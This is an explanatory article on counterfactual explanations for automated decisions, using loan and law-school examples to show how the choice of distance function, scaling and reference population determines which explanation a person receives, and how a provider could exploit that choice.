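# How the choice of distance shapes counterfactual explanations and how they can be manipulated

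## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for an automated system to decide their case the other way. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a loan applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model refuses her. She would have got the loan with a salary of $100,000, or with her present salary and $30,000 in the bank. Both explanations are true, so a lender that wants to send her only one has to choose between them.

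Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations of this kind for machine-learning systems whose inner workings are too complicated to convey to a layperson, such as neural networks with millions of parameters. Anyone can follow a sentence about salary without understanding those workings. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call counterfactual explanations the standard approach in machine-learning research for helping people understand algorithmic decisions and plan around them.

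A model here is a function f that takes a list of facts about a person, called features, and returns a decision or a score that determines the decision. Karimi and colleagues use a simple model that adds the salary to five times the bank balance and approves the application if the total reaches $225,000. The applicant's total is $200,000. The decision boundary is the set of cases where the decision switches. In this example, it is the straight line of salary and balance combinations for which the weighted total is exactly $225,000.

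A counterfactual is valid if the model's decision for it differs from the original decision. Infinitely many counterfactuals are therefore valid for this applicant, because any point on or beyond the line will do, such as $100,000 and $25,000, or $75,000 and $30,000, or $90,000 and $27,000. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states that counterfactual explanations are always truthful about the model because they use its actual predictions rather than an approximation. That is correct, but it applies to every valid counterfactual, so truthfulness cannot determine which one the applicant should get.

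### The search for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues hold that the ideal explanation changes as little as possible. They take from philosophy the notion of the "closest possible world" and turn it into a search. Training a model means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit the data. The search for a counterfactual freezes the weights and adjusts the data instead. It looks for the changed case x′ that minimises

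λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual data and y′ is the output the person would have wanted. The first term is the squared gap between the model's output for the changed case and the wanted output, and it falls to zero when the two agree. The second term is the distance function, which grows as the changed case moves away from the real one. The number λ sets how heavily a missed target weighs against a longer move.

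The applicant's case illustrates the effect of λ. Let f be the lender's total minus the required 225, in thousands of dollars, so that she starts at −25 and the target is 0. Let d be the total number of dollars changed, also in thousands. Adding a dollar to the balance raises the total five times as much as adding a dollar to the salary, so the search changes only the balance, by an amount t. It minimises λ(5t − 25)² + t. For any λ below 0.004 the best t is 0, because any increase in t would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. The best t is 3 at λ = 0.01, 4.8 at 0.1, and 4.98 at 1, just short of the $5,000 she needs.

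This is why Wachter and colleagues raise λ step by step, solving the problem again each time, until the model's output is close enough to the target. In an experiment with a model of diabetes risk, they asked what would bring a patient's score to 0.5 and got answers such as an insulin level of 154.3, which gives 0.51. Later work, such as that of Karimi and colleagues, often states the problem more directly as minimising d(x, x′) among all the cases x′ that the model decides differently from x.

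Either change brings the first term to zero, so the search chose the balance over the salary only because of d. A different d could reverse that choice. If d treated a dollar of savings as more than five times as hard to get as a dollar of salary, the search would return the $100,000 salary. Wachter and colleagues stress how much depends on the distance function, suggest one as a "sensible first choice", and leave it to later research to find suitable distances for different uses.

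With a neural network, chance can also affect the explanation, because the search may get stuck at different answers depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. They note that the other results could serve as alternative explanations.

### What makes one counterfactual better than another

Researchers want a counterfactual to be close to the original case, sparse, plausible and actionable, as well as valid. Proximity is its closeness to the original case under a stated distance, and sparsity is how few features it changes. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, argue that sparsity matters because people find shorter explanations easier to understand, and one method in their review allows at most two changes. Plausibility is how well the counterfactual resembles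 cases that occur in the data. Actionability is whether the person can make the change. Nobody can change their country of birth, and age can only increase. A credit score is harder to classify because it can change, but only as a result of other things the person does.

A counterfactual can be plausible without being actionable, though the two properties are easily confused. A version of the applicant who is ten years younger may be believable as a customer of the bank, but it is useless to her as advice because she cannot become younger.

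These properties can conflict even in the two-feature example. Suppose most people in the lender's records hold about 30 percent of a year's salary in the bank, the savings rate that Karimi and colleagues assume. The nearest counterfactual in dollars, a $75,000 salary with $30,000 in the bank, has her holding 40 percent. The records may contain hardly anyone like that, in which case the model's prediction there rests on little evidence. A $90,000 salary with $27,000 in the bank is also valid and fits the 30 percent pattern exactly, but it is $17,000 from her real position instead of $5,000 and changes two features instead of one. Someone would choose it over the nearest counterfactual only if they put plausibility ahead of proximity and sparsity.

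The same tension appears on real data. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets under identical conditions. It measured sparsity as the share of features changed, and plausibility as the likelihood of the counterfactual under a statistical model of the data. No method was best on every measure, so choosing a best method requires first ranking the properties. The original method of Wachter and colleagues and the later CADEX found close counterfactuals, but some of these could fall where there is little data. SACE, which works from past cases, fitted the data best but moved much further from the starting point.

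*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) sets out nine formal properties and proves which combinations no method can satisfy. One impossible combination requires that an explanation always exists, that it contains only values the person does not already have, and that those values guarantee a different decision whatever the person's other values are. The explanation "$30,000 in the bank" fails the last requirement because it works only while the applicant's salary stays at $75,000. In this toy model, a balance of $45,000 would secure the loan on any salary, but she would have to add four times as much to her savings. For some models, no value gives that guarantee. Wachter and colleagues require less, because their definition holds constant every feature that the explanation does not mention.

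### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

Wachter and colleagues name three things a person may want from an explanation: to understand why the decision was made, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a different result next time. The same explanation can serve one of these purposes well and another poorly.

A single counterfactual explains only part of a decision. The applicant who is told about her bank balance learns that her savings counted, but may never learn that her salary did too. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that the omission can be more serious. A method that looks for the easiest change may leave out that the decision depended largely on something the person cannot change, such as race, and the person may then believe that the outcome was under their control.

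Contesting concerns a decision already made. Wachter and colleagues have in mind a case where an explanation points to low income and the applicant shows that the lender had her income wrong. But suppose the lender's file lists $75,000 for an applicant who earns $100,000. The explanation about salary leads her to the error, while the one about the bank balance is just as true of the model but gives her no reason to check her recorded salary. Huang and Grote are pessimistic for similar reasons. They ask whether an explanation gives a person enough grounds to demand that the decision be revoked, and they judge counterfactuals inefficient for finding errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. They treat whether an institution should use the model at all as a separate question, for experts to answer from the model's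 record over the whole population.

Researchers use the term "recourse" for changing the next decision. Recourse requires a change that the applicant can make, and the lender must still be using much the same model when she reapplies.

The word "counterfactual" also causes confusion about recourse. In research on causation, a counterfactual describes what would have happened to a person had something been otherwise, including everything that would have followed from that change. A counterfactual explanation describes how the model's output would change if some entries in the person's file were altered and the rest held fixed. The two give different answers when features influence one another. Karimi and colleagues calculate that if the applicant saves 30 percent of what she earns, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because her balance also rises by $3,000. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko,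 Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example with the opposite effect, in which the lender looks at income minus spending and people who earn more also spend more. If half of every extra dollar goes on spending, the applicant needs twice the raise that the explanation names. If all of it does, no raise will help. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, arguing that accurate ones are hard to build and that a person checking a file for mistakes can reasonably treat the entries as independent. This reasoning is a better defence of using the explanations to contest decisions than of using them for recourse.

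### Provider, recipient and auditor

The provider, usually the organisation that made the decision, issues the explanation. The recipient is the person the explanation is about. An auditor is an outsider who checks the explanations or the model behind them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, describe all these roles and ask when the people in them want the same thing. A company that builds a system for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both gain from the most informative explanation available, so Bordt and colleagues call their setting cooperative. The setting is adversarial when a lender has refused an applicant. The lender can foresee that she may use the explanation to challenge the decision, for instance as discriminatory, so it has reason to prefer an explanation that gives her little to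 challenge. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations computed after the decision are unsuitable for adversarial settings. How far that holds for counterfactuals depends on how much freedom the provider has in choosing among them.

Barocas and colleagues think a provider has considerable room to choose which explanation to give, and they point out that it may have several interests at once. A lender sets interest rates as well as approving or rejecting applications, so it could choose to explain how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most. It also wants to protect its model from competitors and from applicants who would game it, which gives it a reason to disclose little. In the toy example, two explanations would reveal the whole rule to an applicant who guessed that it was linear, because two points fix a straight line. Real models have far more features, but Barocas and colleagues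 warn that a large and varied set of explanations, or a tool for trying out changes freely, could eventually let outsiders reconstruct them too.

Not all experts see a conflict here. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts expect from explanations under EU data protection law. Its questionnaire found no concern about conflicts of interest, but interview participants spoke of balancing the bank's interests against those of its clients, and of not wanting to "reveal more than necessary". One thought that a simple, well-framed explanation could resolve such conflicts.

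The recipient and the auditor can also want different things. If the search never proposes a change of race, an applicant looking for a way to get the loan loses nothing, but an auditor who suspects discrimination won't see the counterfactual that would have shown it. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving individuals and outside auditors access to a service through which they could request counterfactuals from the provider, or perhaps compute their own. The choice between these arrangements matters because whoever computes the explanation also picks the distance function.

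## How the distance function selects the explanation

Suppose a lender approves a loan when the applicant's income in thousands of euros, plus four times her years in her current job, is at least 60. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and two years in her job scores 48, which is 12 short. She would get the loan with €12,000 more income, three more years in the job, or a suitable combination of the two. Each of these changes would take her exactly to the decision boundary, and the distance function determines which one the explanation gives her.

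Most distances start from the size of the change in each feature, cₖ = |x′ₖ − xₖ| for feature k, and differ in how they combine these sizes. The table gives the simplest formulas and the nearest counterfactual for this applicant under each one. Where a formula divides by a scale sₖ or a MAD, the divisor is 10 for income (€10,000) and 2 for years.

| Distance | Formula | Kind of change it favours | Nearest change for the applicant |
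|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features with cₖ > 0 | few changes, however large | any large enough change to one feature |
| L1 | Σ cₖ | few changes, where one unit raises the total most | 3 more years |
| L1 over MAD | Σ cₖ / MADₖ | few changes, in features that vary widely between people | €12,000 more |
| Squared L2 | Σ cₖ² | small changes to many features | about €700 more and 2.8 more years |
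| Scaled squared L2 | Σ (cₖ / sₖ)² | small changes to many features, relative to each feature's spread | about €7,300 more and 1.2 more years |
| Scaled L∞ | largest cₖ / sₖ | no single large change | about €6,700 more and 1.3 more years |

L1, also known as the Manhattan distance, is the distance researchers have explored most, according to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under L1, every unit of change adds the same amount of distance. Under squared L2, the second unit of change in a feature adds three times as much as the first, so spreading a change across several features gives a smaller distance than making it all in one. Taking the square root gives the ordinary Euclidean distance, which has different values but the same nearest counterfactual. L0 counts only how many features change, so changing income alone gives the same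 distance as changing years alone, and a raise of €1 million gives the same distance as a raise of €12,000.

### Units, scales and the reference population

Raw L1 selects the three years because 3 is less than 12. But this compares years with thousands of euros, so the result depends on the units the lender uses. If the lender recorded time in the job in months, the comparison would be 36 against 12, and the applicant would be told that she needs €12,000 more.

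Dividing by a scale removes the units. The "sensible first choice" that Wachter and colleagues suggested is L1 over MAD, where

MADₖ = median over people j of |Xⱼₖ − median of feature k|

Take five people with incomes of 28, 35, 40, 50 and 95 thousand euros. The median is 40, the distances from it are 12, 5, 0, 10 and 55, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 10. If the same people have spent 1, 2, 4, 6 and 15 years in their jobs, the median is 4 and the MAD is 2. Measured in MADs, the applicant's €12,000 change in income is 12/10 = 1.2 and her three-year change in job tenure is 3/2 = 1.5, so the income change is now smaller.

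The reasoning behind this scale is that a feature that varies a lot across the data can change a lot while the case stays close to the original. *Latent-CF* (2020), which uses the measure as a comparison method, notes that it also discourages changes to features that vary little.

*GeCo* (2021), a system for finding counterfactuals quickly, divides by the feature's range and mentions the MAD and the standard deviation as alternatives for when the range is unbounded or unknown. These scales can select different features. Suppose the highest earner of the five made €60,000 instead of €95,000. The MAD of income would still be 10, but the standard deviation would fall from 23.8 to 11.3 and the range from 67 to 32. The standard deviation of years is 5.0 and the range is 14. L1 divided by either the standard deviation or the range would select income when the highest earner makes €95,000 and years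 when that person makes €60,000. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD partly because it resists outliers.

The MAD does, however, depend on the reference population, which could be everyone who ever applied, the lender's present borrowers, or a national sample. Suppose the lender uses public employees, whose pay varies less, and five of them earn 32, 34, 40, 46 and 60 thousand. The MAD of income is then 6. If the MAD of years is still 2, the applicant's €12,000 is a distance of 2.0 and the three years are a distance of 1.5, so the explanation goes back to "three more years", although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. A lender that had seen both explanations could defend either population as reasonable.

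### Why weighted L1 changes only one feature

A short derivation shows what drives these reversals. Let wₖ be the model's weight on feature k (1 for income, 4 for years), sₖ the feature's scale in the distance, and S the shortfall. Moving feature k by one unit of distance means changing it by sₖ, which raises the total by at most |wₖ|sₖ. If a counterfactual uses an amount tₖ of distance on each feature, the total therefore rises by at most

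Σ |wₖ|sₖtₖ ≤ (largest |wₖ|sₖ) × Σ tₖ

The rise must be at least S, so the distance Σ tₖ must be at least S divided by the largest |wₖ|sₖ. Changing only the feature with that largest product achieves this minimum. With a linear boundary, minimizing weighted L1 distance therefore changes only the feature with the largest product of absolute model weight and scale.

For the loan, the products are 1 × 10 = 10 for income and 4 × 2 = 8 for years, so the nearest counterfactual changes income, at a distance of 12/10 = 1.2. If the MAD of income is 6 instead, the products are 6 and 8, and the nearest counterfactual changes years, at a distance of 12/8 = 1.5. The switch happens when the MAD of income is exactly 8, where every mixture of the two changes is equally near.

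That comparison depends on the model and the reference population, not on the applicant's own income, years in the job or shortfall. Every applicant this lender refuses will therefore be told about the same feature, even though the explanation looks personal, and only the amount will vary. With MADs of 10 and 2, an applicant with an income of €20,000 and nine years in the job, whose shortfall is 4, is told that she needs €4,000 more.

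The rule has limits. If a feature can't move far enough, or the search holds it fixed, other features have to make up the shortfall. If the decision boundary curves, the effective weights vary from place to place, and the selected feature may vary too. Where the rule does hold, the search is easy. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) shows that combining a linear model with weighted L1 distance gives a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly.

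The same reasoning extends to other distances. A general formula in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) implies that, for a linear boundary, the distance to the nearest counterfactual is the shortfall divided by the "dual norm" of the weights. The dual norm is the largest rise in the total that one unit of distance can produce. For the loan with scales 10 and 2, it is 10 under L1, √(10² + 8²) ≈ 12.8 under L2, and 10 + 8 = 18 under L∞.

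Scaled L2 changes each feature in proportion to wₖsₖ², so it changes every feature with nonzero weight in the model. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a model with two features, one of which is informative about the outcome. The other, a "suppressor", carries no information about the outcome but lets the model subtract noise from the informative feature. The nearest counterfactual in Euclidean distance changes both features whenever their noise is correlated, and the paper warns that a reader could wrongly infer a correlation or causal influence from the change to the suppressor. Weighted L1 would change only one of the two, but not necessarily the informative one.

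### The law school experiment

Wachter and colleagues tested three distances on records of law students. They trained a small neural network to predict a student's first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and LSAT (law school entrance exam) score. For five students, they asked what inputs would have produced a prediction of 0, the average. Students 1 and 2 were above average, so their counterfactuals describe a worse result. Each cell below gives the grade-point average followed by the LSAT score.

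| Student | Actual data | Unscaled L2 | Scaled L2 | L1 over MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (white) | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 (white) | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 (black) | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| 4 (black) | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.6, 35.7, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| 5 (white) | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

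Unscaled L2 gives four of the five students an impossible grade average, since American averages normally run from 0 to 4. Grade averages differ between students by a point or two and test scores by tens of points, but unscaled L2 treats a one-point change in either as equally large. Scaled L2 gives believable grade averages and changes both features. L1 over MAD changes the test score but no grade averages, much as the rule for linear models would suggest, although this network is not linear.

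The scaled L2 distance in this experiment still depends somewhat on units, because Wachter and colleagues divided each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation instead of its variance. Changing a feature by one standard deviation therefore adds to the distance an amount equal to that standard deviation, which is larger for test scores than for grades.

The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the search at first treated it as an ordinary number. Student 5, who is white, received a race of −1.0 under unscaled L2, −0.4 under scaled L2 and 0.1 under L1 over MAD. To avoid such values, the researchers ran each search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the nearer result. In the resulting counterfactuals, shown in the table, both black students become white and the white students stay white under all three distances.

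Restricting race to its two real values also produced the impossible grades. When race could vary freely, unscaled L2 changed no grade average by more than 0.2, because a meaningless shift in race produced most of the change in the prediction. With race restricted, changing grades added the next least distance.

Wachter and colleagues read the changes of race as evidence that the network's predictions for those students depend on race. They warn that the absence of such changes does not show that predictions are independent of race. The white students' explanations, for example, include no change of race, although they come from the same network.

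*Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) objects that L1 distance scaled by the median absolute deviation (MAD) fails for yes/no features, because their MAD is zero and the formula divides by it. The exception is a feature that splits the population exactly in half. Someone has to choose another scale for the other yes/no features, and that scale sets how readily a change of race, sex or home ownership appears in the explanations.

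### Distances that use more of the data

The formulas so far ignore how features go together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

√((x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains measures of how much each feature varies and how closely each pair varies together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to L2 scaled by standard deviations. Suppose instead that income and years in the job have standard deviations of €10,000 and 2 years and a correlation of 0.9. An extra €12,000 with no extra years is now at a distance of 2.75 instead of 1.2, because few people combine a high income with a short time in the job. The nearest counterfactual adds about €6,700 and 1.3 years, at a distance of 0.68.

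A strong negative correlation can lead to odd advice. At −0.9, the nearest counterfactual is €16,800 more income and 1.2 *fewer* years in the job, even though more years count in a person's favour in the model. This counterfactual follows the data, in which people with higher incomes have spent less time in their jobs.

*FOCUS* (2019), a method for models built from decision trees, also offers the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two cases, and therefore on the ratios between each case's features. Multiplying both of the applicant's figures by 1.25 gives €50,000 and 2.5 years, which is exactly enough for the loan and is at a cosine distance of zero from the original figures. Every larger multiple is also at zero, so this distance does not limit how large a proportional change can be.

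Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, measure changes by how many people they would take the applicant past. Let Qₖ(x) be the share of the target population, meaning the people to whom the lender will apply the model, whose value for feature k is at most x. Their maximum percentile shift is

largest over k of |Qₖ(x′ₖ) − Qₖ(xₖ)|

Suppose €12,000 would move the applicant up 20 percentile points in income, three years would move her up 30 points in time in the job, and percentiles rise evenly in between. The best answer is then €7,200 and 1.2 years, a shift of 12 points in each. Like L∞, this measure spreads the change across features. If the best answer has a value of 0.25, every change that works moves at least one feature by 25 percentile points or more. The result no longer depends on the features' units, though it still depends on the population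 used to compute the percentiles. By default, the measure treats a percentile point as equally hard to gain in any feature, but Ustun and colleagues suggest that an expert could adjust this.

For choosing which options to show a person, they propose a different function, the total log-percentile shift. For increases it amounts to

Σ log[(1 − Qₖ(xₖ)) / (1 − Qₖ(x′ₖ))]

Ustun and colleagues print the fraction inverted, which would make the distance for every increase negative. As written here, the distance from the 90th to the 95th percentile is 0.69, and from the 50th to the 55th it is 0.11. Which feature is easiest to change therefore depends on the person's starting point, unlike under weighted L1 with a linear model. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) uses a symmetric version in which changes are harder from either end of the distribution.

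Distances that penalise implausible cases add a second term:

d(x, x′) + λ · p(x′)

where p(x′) grows as the counterfactual becomes less like real cases. A method called DACE takes a Mahalanobis distance for d and the local outlier factor for p. The local outlier factor compares how densely data surround a case with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours, so that isolated cases score high. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) builds on this cost function for credit approval. Another penalty is the average distance from the counterfactual to the training cases closest to it.

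The size of λ can change which explanation is selected, just as the choice of scale can. Suppose the applicant's file with €12,000 more income has an outlier factor of 2.0, because few people with two years in a job earn that much, and her file with three more years in the job has a factor of 1.1. Their L1 over MAD distances are 1.2 and 1.5, so adding λ times the outlier factors gives totals of 1.2 + 2.0λ and 1.5 + 1.1λ. The income change has the lower total when λ is below one third, and the three extra years have the lower total when λ is above it.

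A search can also exclude unrealistic cases outright. Xu and Wu (2024), in *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish the nearest counterfactual among all combinations of numbers from the nearest one within the region where real data lie. They illustrate why the restriction is needed with a medical counterfactual that would require a patient's height to change by three metres.

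### Categories and ties

Features such as housing status or occupation have no natural size of change. Gower's distance, a common choice for mixed data, averages over all n features:

(1/n) × (Σ cₖ / rangeₖ for numerical features + number of categorical features changed)

Under this formula, switching from renting to owning a home adds as much distance as moving from the lowest income in the data to the highest. Incomes among the five people in the first reference population span €67,000, so a €12,000 change adds 0.18 times as much distance as a category change. If the highest earner made €1 million, it would add only 0.012 times as much, and the nearest counterfactual would almost never change a category if a change in income could produce the same outcome.

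How a category is encoded also affects the result. Many models use "one-hot" encoding, with a separate 0/1 column for each possible value. Switching from renting to owning then changes two columns, so L0 and L1 applied to the columns count this as two changes, while switching a yes/no feature stored in one column counts as one. A search that doesn't constrain the columns may also return someone who both rents and owns. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) measures the change on the original feature, so that it counts once, and requires every counterfactual to contain a valid combination of columns. Ustun and colleagues can add similar constraints to their search.

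Designers can measure the distance between ordered categories in different ways. Karimi and colleagues divide the number of steps by the range, so moving up one of five education levels counts as a quarter of the maximum distance. If a designer treated education as unordered, the same step would count as the full distance.

Several methods let users directly set how much changing a feature adds to the distance. *ElliCE* (2026) allows a separate weight for each categorical feature, and *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (2022) uses the user's difficulty rating for every feature. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) supports different penalties for raising and lowering the same feature. The R package *counterfactuals* (2023) accepts any distance function the user writes, and its documentation shows how to replace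 Gower's distance with L0 in a few lines of code. None of these options establishes whether the chosen distance matches the effort a person would need to make the changes.

Even a fully specified distance can leave several counterfactuals tied for nearest. Suppose the lender records income in steps of €5,000 and time in the job in whole years. Under L1 with MADs of €10,000 and two years, the applicant has four nearest counterfactuals, all at a distance of 1.5: €15,000 more income, €10,000 more and one more year in the job, €5,000 more and two more years, or three more years alone. Which one she hears about depends on something other than the distance, such as the order in which the software examines them.

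An experiment by Karimi and colleagues shows how both ties and the choice of distance affect explanations on real data. They used the Adult dataset, which contains US census records, and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For 500 people with a negative prediction, they found the nearest counterfactual under three distances. This counterfactual changed the person's age in 13.2 percent of cases under L0, 20.4 percent under L1 and 84.4 percent under L∞. Someone who read only the L∞ explanations would conclude that age was central to almost every decision, even though the L0 explanations of the same model seldom involve age.

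The researchers then held age fixed and searched for new counterfactuals for the people whose nearest one had changed their age. Under L0, there were 66 such people. Changing only occupation was enough for 8 of them, and changing only capital gains was enough for 19. These alternatives were exactly as near as the originals, so for at least 27 of the 66, age appeared in the explanation only because of how the software broke a tie. Under L1, holding age fixed roughly doubled the average distance, which suggests that changing age was usually by far the nearest option.

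Mixing distances can break ties. Karimi and colleagues allow any weighted combination of L0, L1 and L∞, and *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) gives equal weight to Gower's distance and the share of features changed. In the original loan example, with continuous values, adding even a small amount of L1 over MAD to L0 would select the €12,000.

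Ustun and colleagues produce a list of possible changes, which they call a flipset, instead of a single one. Their method finds the change that minimizes the cost function, excludes that combination of features, and searches again. For one person refused credit, the options included raising the latest payment from nothing to $790, or having a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one. The cost function still determines the amounts within each option and, if the list is short, which options appear on it.

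### Distances centred on the applicant

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, argue that the usual distances are flawed because they measure everything from the applicant, and that rescaling does not fix this. Their argument uses a linear model and normally distributed data. In that setting, minimising the squared difference between the model's output and the target, plus a multiple of squared L2 distance, is the same as finding the most probable point under two assumptions. The first is that the model's output should be near the target, and the second is that counterfactuals are normally distributed around the applicant. The second assumption does not depend on how real people are distributed, so the resulting counterfactuals can lie almost entirely where there are no people.

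Their alternative treats the applicant and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same population. If μ is the population average and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets how closely the two resemble each other, the distance becomes

(x′ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − m), with m = αx + (1 − α)μ

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance measured from a point between the applicant and the average person. Suppose the average person in the loan data earns €50,000 and has five years in the job, the standard deviations are €10,000 and 2 years with no correlation, and α is 0.5. The distance is then measured from €45,000 and 3.5 years, which gives a total of 59. The nearest point on the boundary is about €45,600 and 3.6 years. The applicant would be told she needs €5,600 and 1.6 years more, compared with €7,300 and 1.2 years under ordinary scaled L2. The change in years is larger and the change in income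 smaller because, relative to the spread of each feature, she is further below average in years than in income.

Williams and colleagues put the new distance into four existing methods and tested each on four datasets. For each counterfactual, they measured the share of the five nearest real cases that had the desired outcome. This share rose in all sixteen comparisons, while the Euclidean distance from the original case increased in fifteen. Some of the gains were small in absolute terms, such as the rise from 5.8 to 11.5 percent with the search method of Wachter and colleagues on the Adult data. FACE, a method that picks its counterfactuals from among real cases, had already reached 61.2 percent on that dataset with the ordinary distance, so the search method mattered more there than the distance.

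The counterfactuals also became less simple. On a dataset of home equity loans, the number of changes that the Wachter search could have undone without losing the desired decision rose from 1.8 to 6.9 per counterfactual. The authors attribute this to data that vary mostly along a direction the model hardly uses, which leads the search to make many small changes elsewhere.

They also asked online participants to choose the more satisfying of two explanations. Across 430 comparisons on German credit data, participants slightly preferred the new approach to FACE and to DiCE, a method that looks for several close but different counterfactuals, but neither preference was statistically significant. On a synthetic lung cancer dataset, participants significantly preferred DiCE to FACE, even though DiCE ignores how the features depend on one another. The reasons participants gave fit poorly with the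 usual case for sparse explanations. In the credit comparisons, they gave greater detail as the main reason for 28 choices and fewer changes for only 2. However, the participants were paid online workers judging hypothetical cases, not applicants who had to act on the advice.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard distance. Amgoud and Cooper note that existing methods define the "closest" case differently. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations of AI systems, reports that the field also lacks a consensus on which metrics to use for that evaluation.

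The choice of distance can decide which method looks better in a comparison. The benchmark by Furman and colleagues measures proximity by Euclidean distance for numerical features and combines it with a count of changed categories for mixed data. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses L1 distance. With scales of €10,000 and 2 years, the loan applicant's €12,000 change has a distance of 1.2 under both measures. The mixed change of €7,300 and 1.2 years has a distance of 0.94 under Euclidean distance and 1.32 under L1. A method that proposed the mixed change would therefore score better than one that proposed the €12,000 change in a Euclidean benchmark, but worse in an L1 benchmark.

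## Whether the distances in use measure real effort

A lender that offers the nearest counterfactual as advice assumes that people prefer the change its formula ranks as smallest and will act on it. For the applicant who earns €40,000 and has two years in her job, the L1 distance scaled by MAD is 1.2 for €12,000 more income and 1.5 for three more years in the job. These figures measure her effort only if features that vary more between people are also easier for her to change. A colleague with an identical file would get the same advice, even if he expected a promotion next month and her pay had just been frozen.

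Researchers were slow to test this assumption with people. When Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues wrote *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), they knew of only one earlier study of whether people accept the counterfactuals that these formulas select.

### Distance and willingness to act

For that earlier study, *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and had no loans already. Each imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income, and submitted a profile of 16 features such as education, job position, years of service and working hours. Two weeks later, everyone received a refusal and five alternative profiles, presented as plans for getting the loan. The researchers picked these from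 4,057 profiles collected beforehand. One had the fewest changes, one was nearest by L1 distance with each feature divided by its range, and three were random, to give a wide spread of distances.

Participants gave each plan two ratings from 1 to 7, one for whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and one for whether they would carry it out to get the loan. The researchers dropped 72 ratings of plans that included a change the participant considered impossible, which left 1,738.

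Neither distance predicted whether people found the explanation reasonable. People disbelieved some of the nearest counterfactuals. One participant, whose plan replaced a junior college degree with a university degree, wrote "That's it?" and gave it a 2. Another gave a 7 to a plan with ten changes, including going from employee to company president, because the two careers were so different. That plan is useless as advice, but the participant found it a convincing reason for the refusal.

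People were most willing to act on the smallest changes, and their willingness fell as the distance grew, then levelled off. This gives some support to offering the nearest counterfactual when it is very close. When all the options are far away, their distances give little indication of which one a person would rather attempt.

The design makes the first result harder to interpret. The imaginary lender refused any loan above a quarter of annual income, so everyone failed on income alone. The researchers left income out of the profiles because otherwise every plan would have recommended raising it. None of the changes participants saw would have altered the decision by itself, so those who doubted that a degree could have made the difference were right. Participants may have given low ratings as much because the listed changes were irrelevant as because the distances were short. The second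 result is less affected by this problem, but it concerns actions that people said they would take and did not have to carry out.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 language models an adapted version of the task, using German credit data and 200 plans that each changed the decision of the model they explained. All 14 gave lower willingness ratings to more distant plans, with rank correlations between L1 distance and willingness ranging from −0.15 to −0.76. The researchers had no human ratings of the same plans, so they could compare the language models with people only on the direction of the effect. This matters if language models are to stand in for people, because a model that follows the distance more closely than people do would make the distance look like a better measure of effort than it is.

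Choosing between two plans is closer to what an applicant with several options faces. In a pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, 20 paid online workers each made 20 such choices. In each pair, one plan was nearer under L1 distance scaled by range, and the other was nearer when the researchers also weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. The workers chose the plan that was nearer without these weights about 64 percent of the time, so the weights made the distance worse at predicting their choices.

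This may be because the workers disagreed about how hard each feature is to change. One ranked credit score second easiest of the five features, and another ranked it hardest, so no single set of weights can fit both workers.

### Learning costs from comparisons

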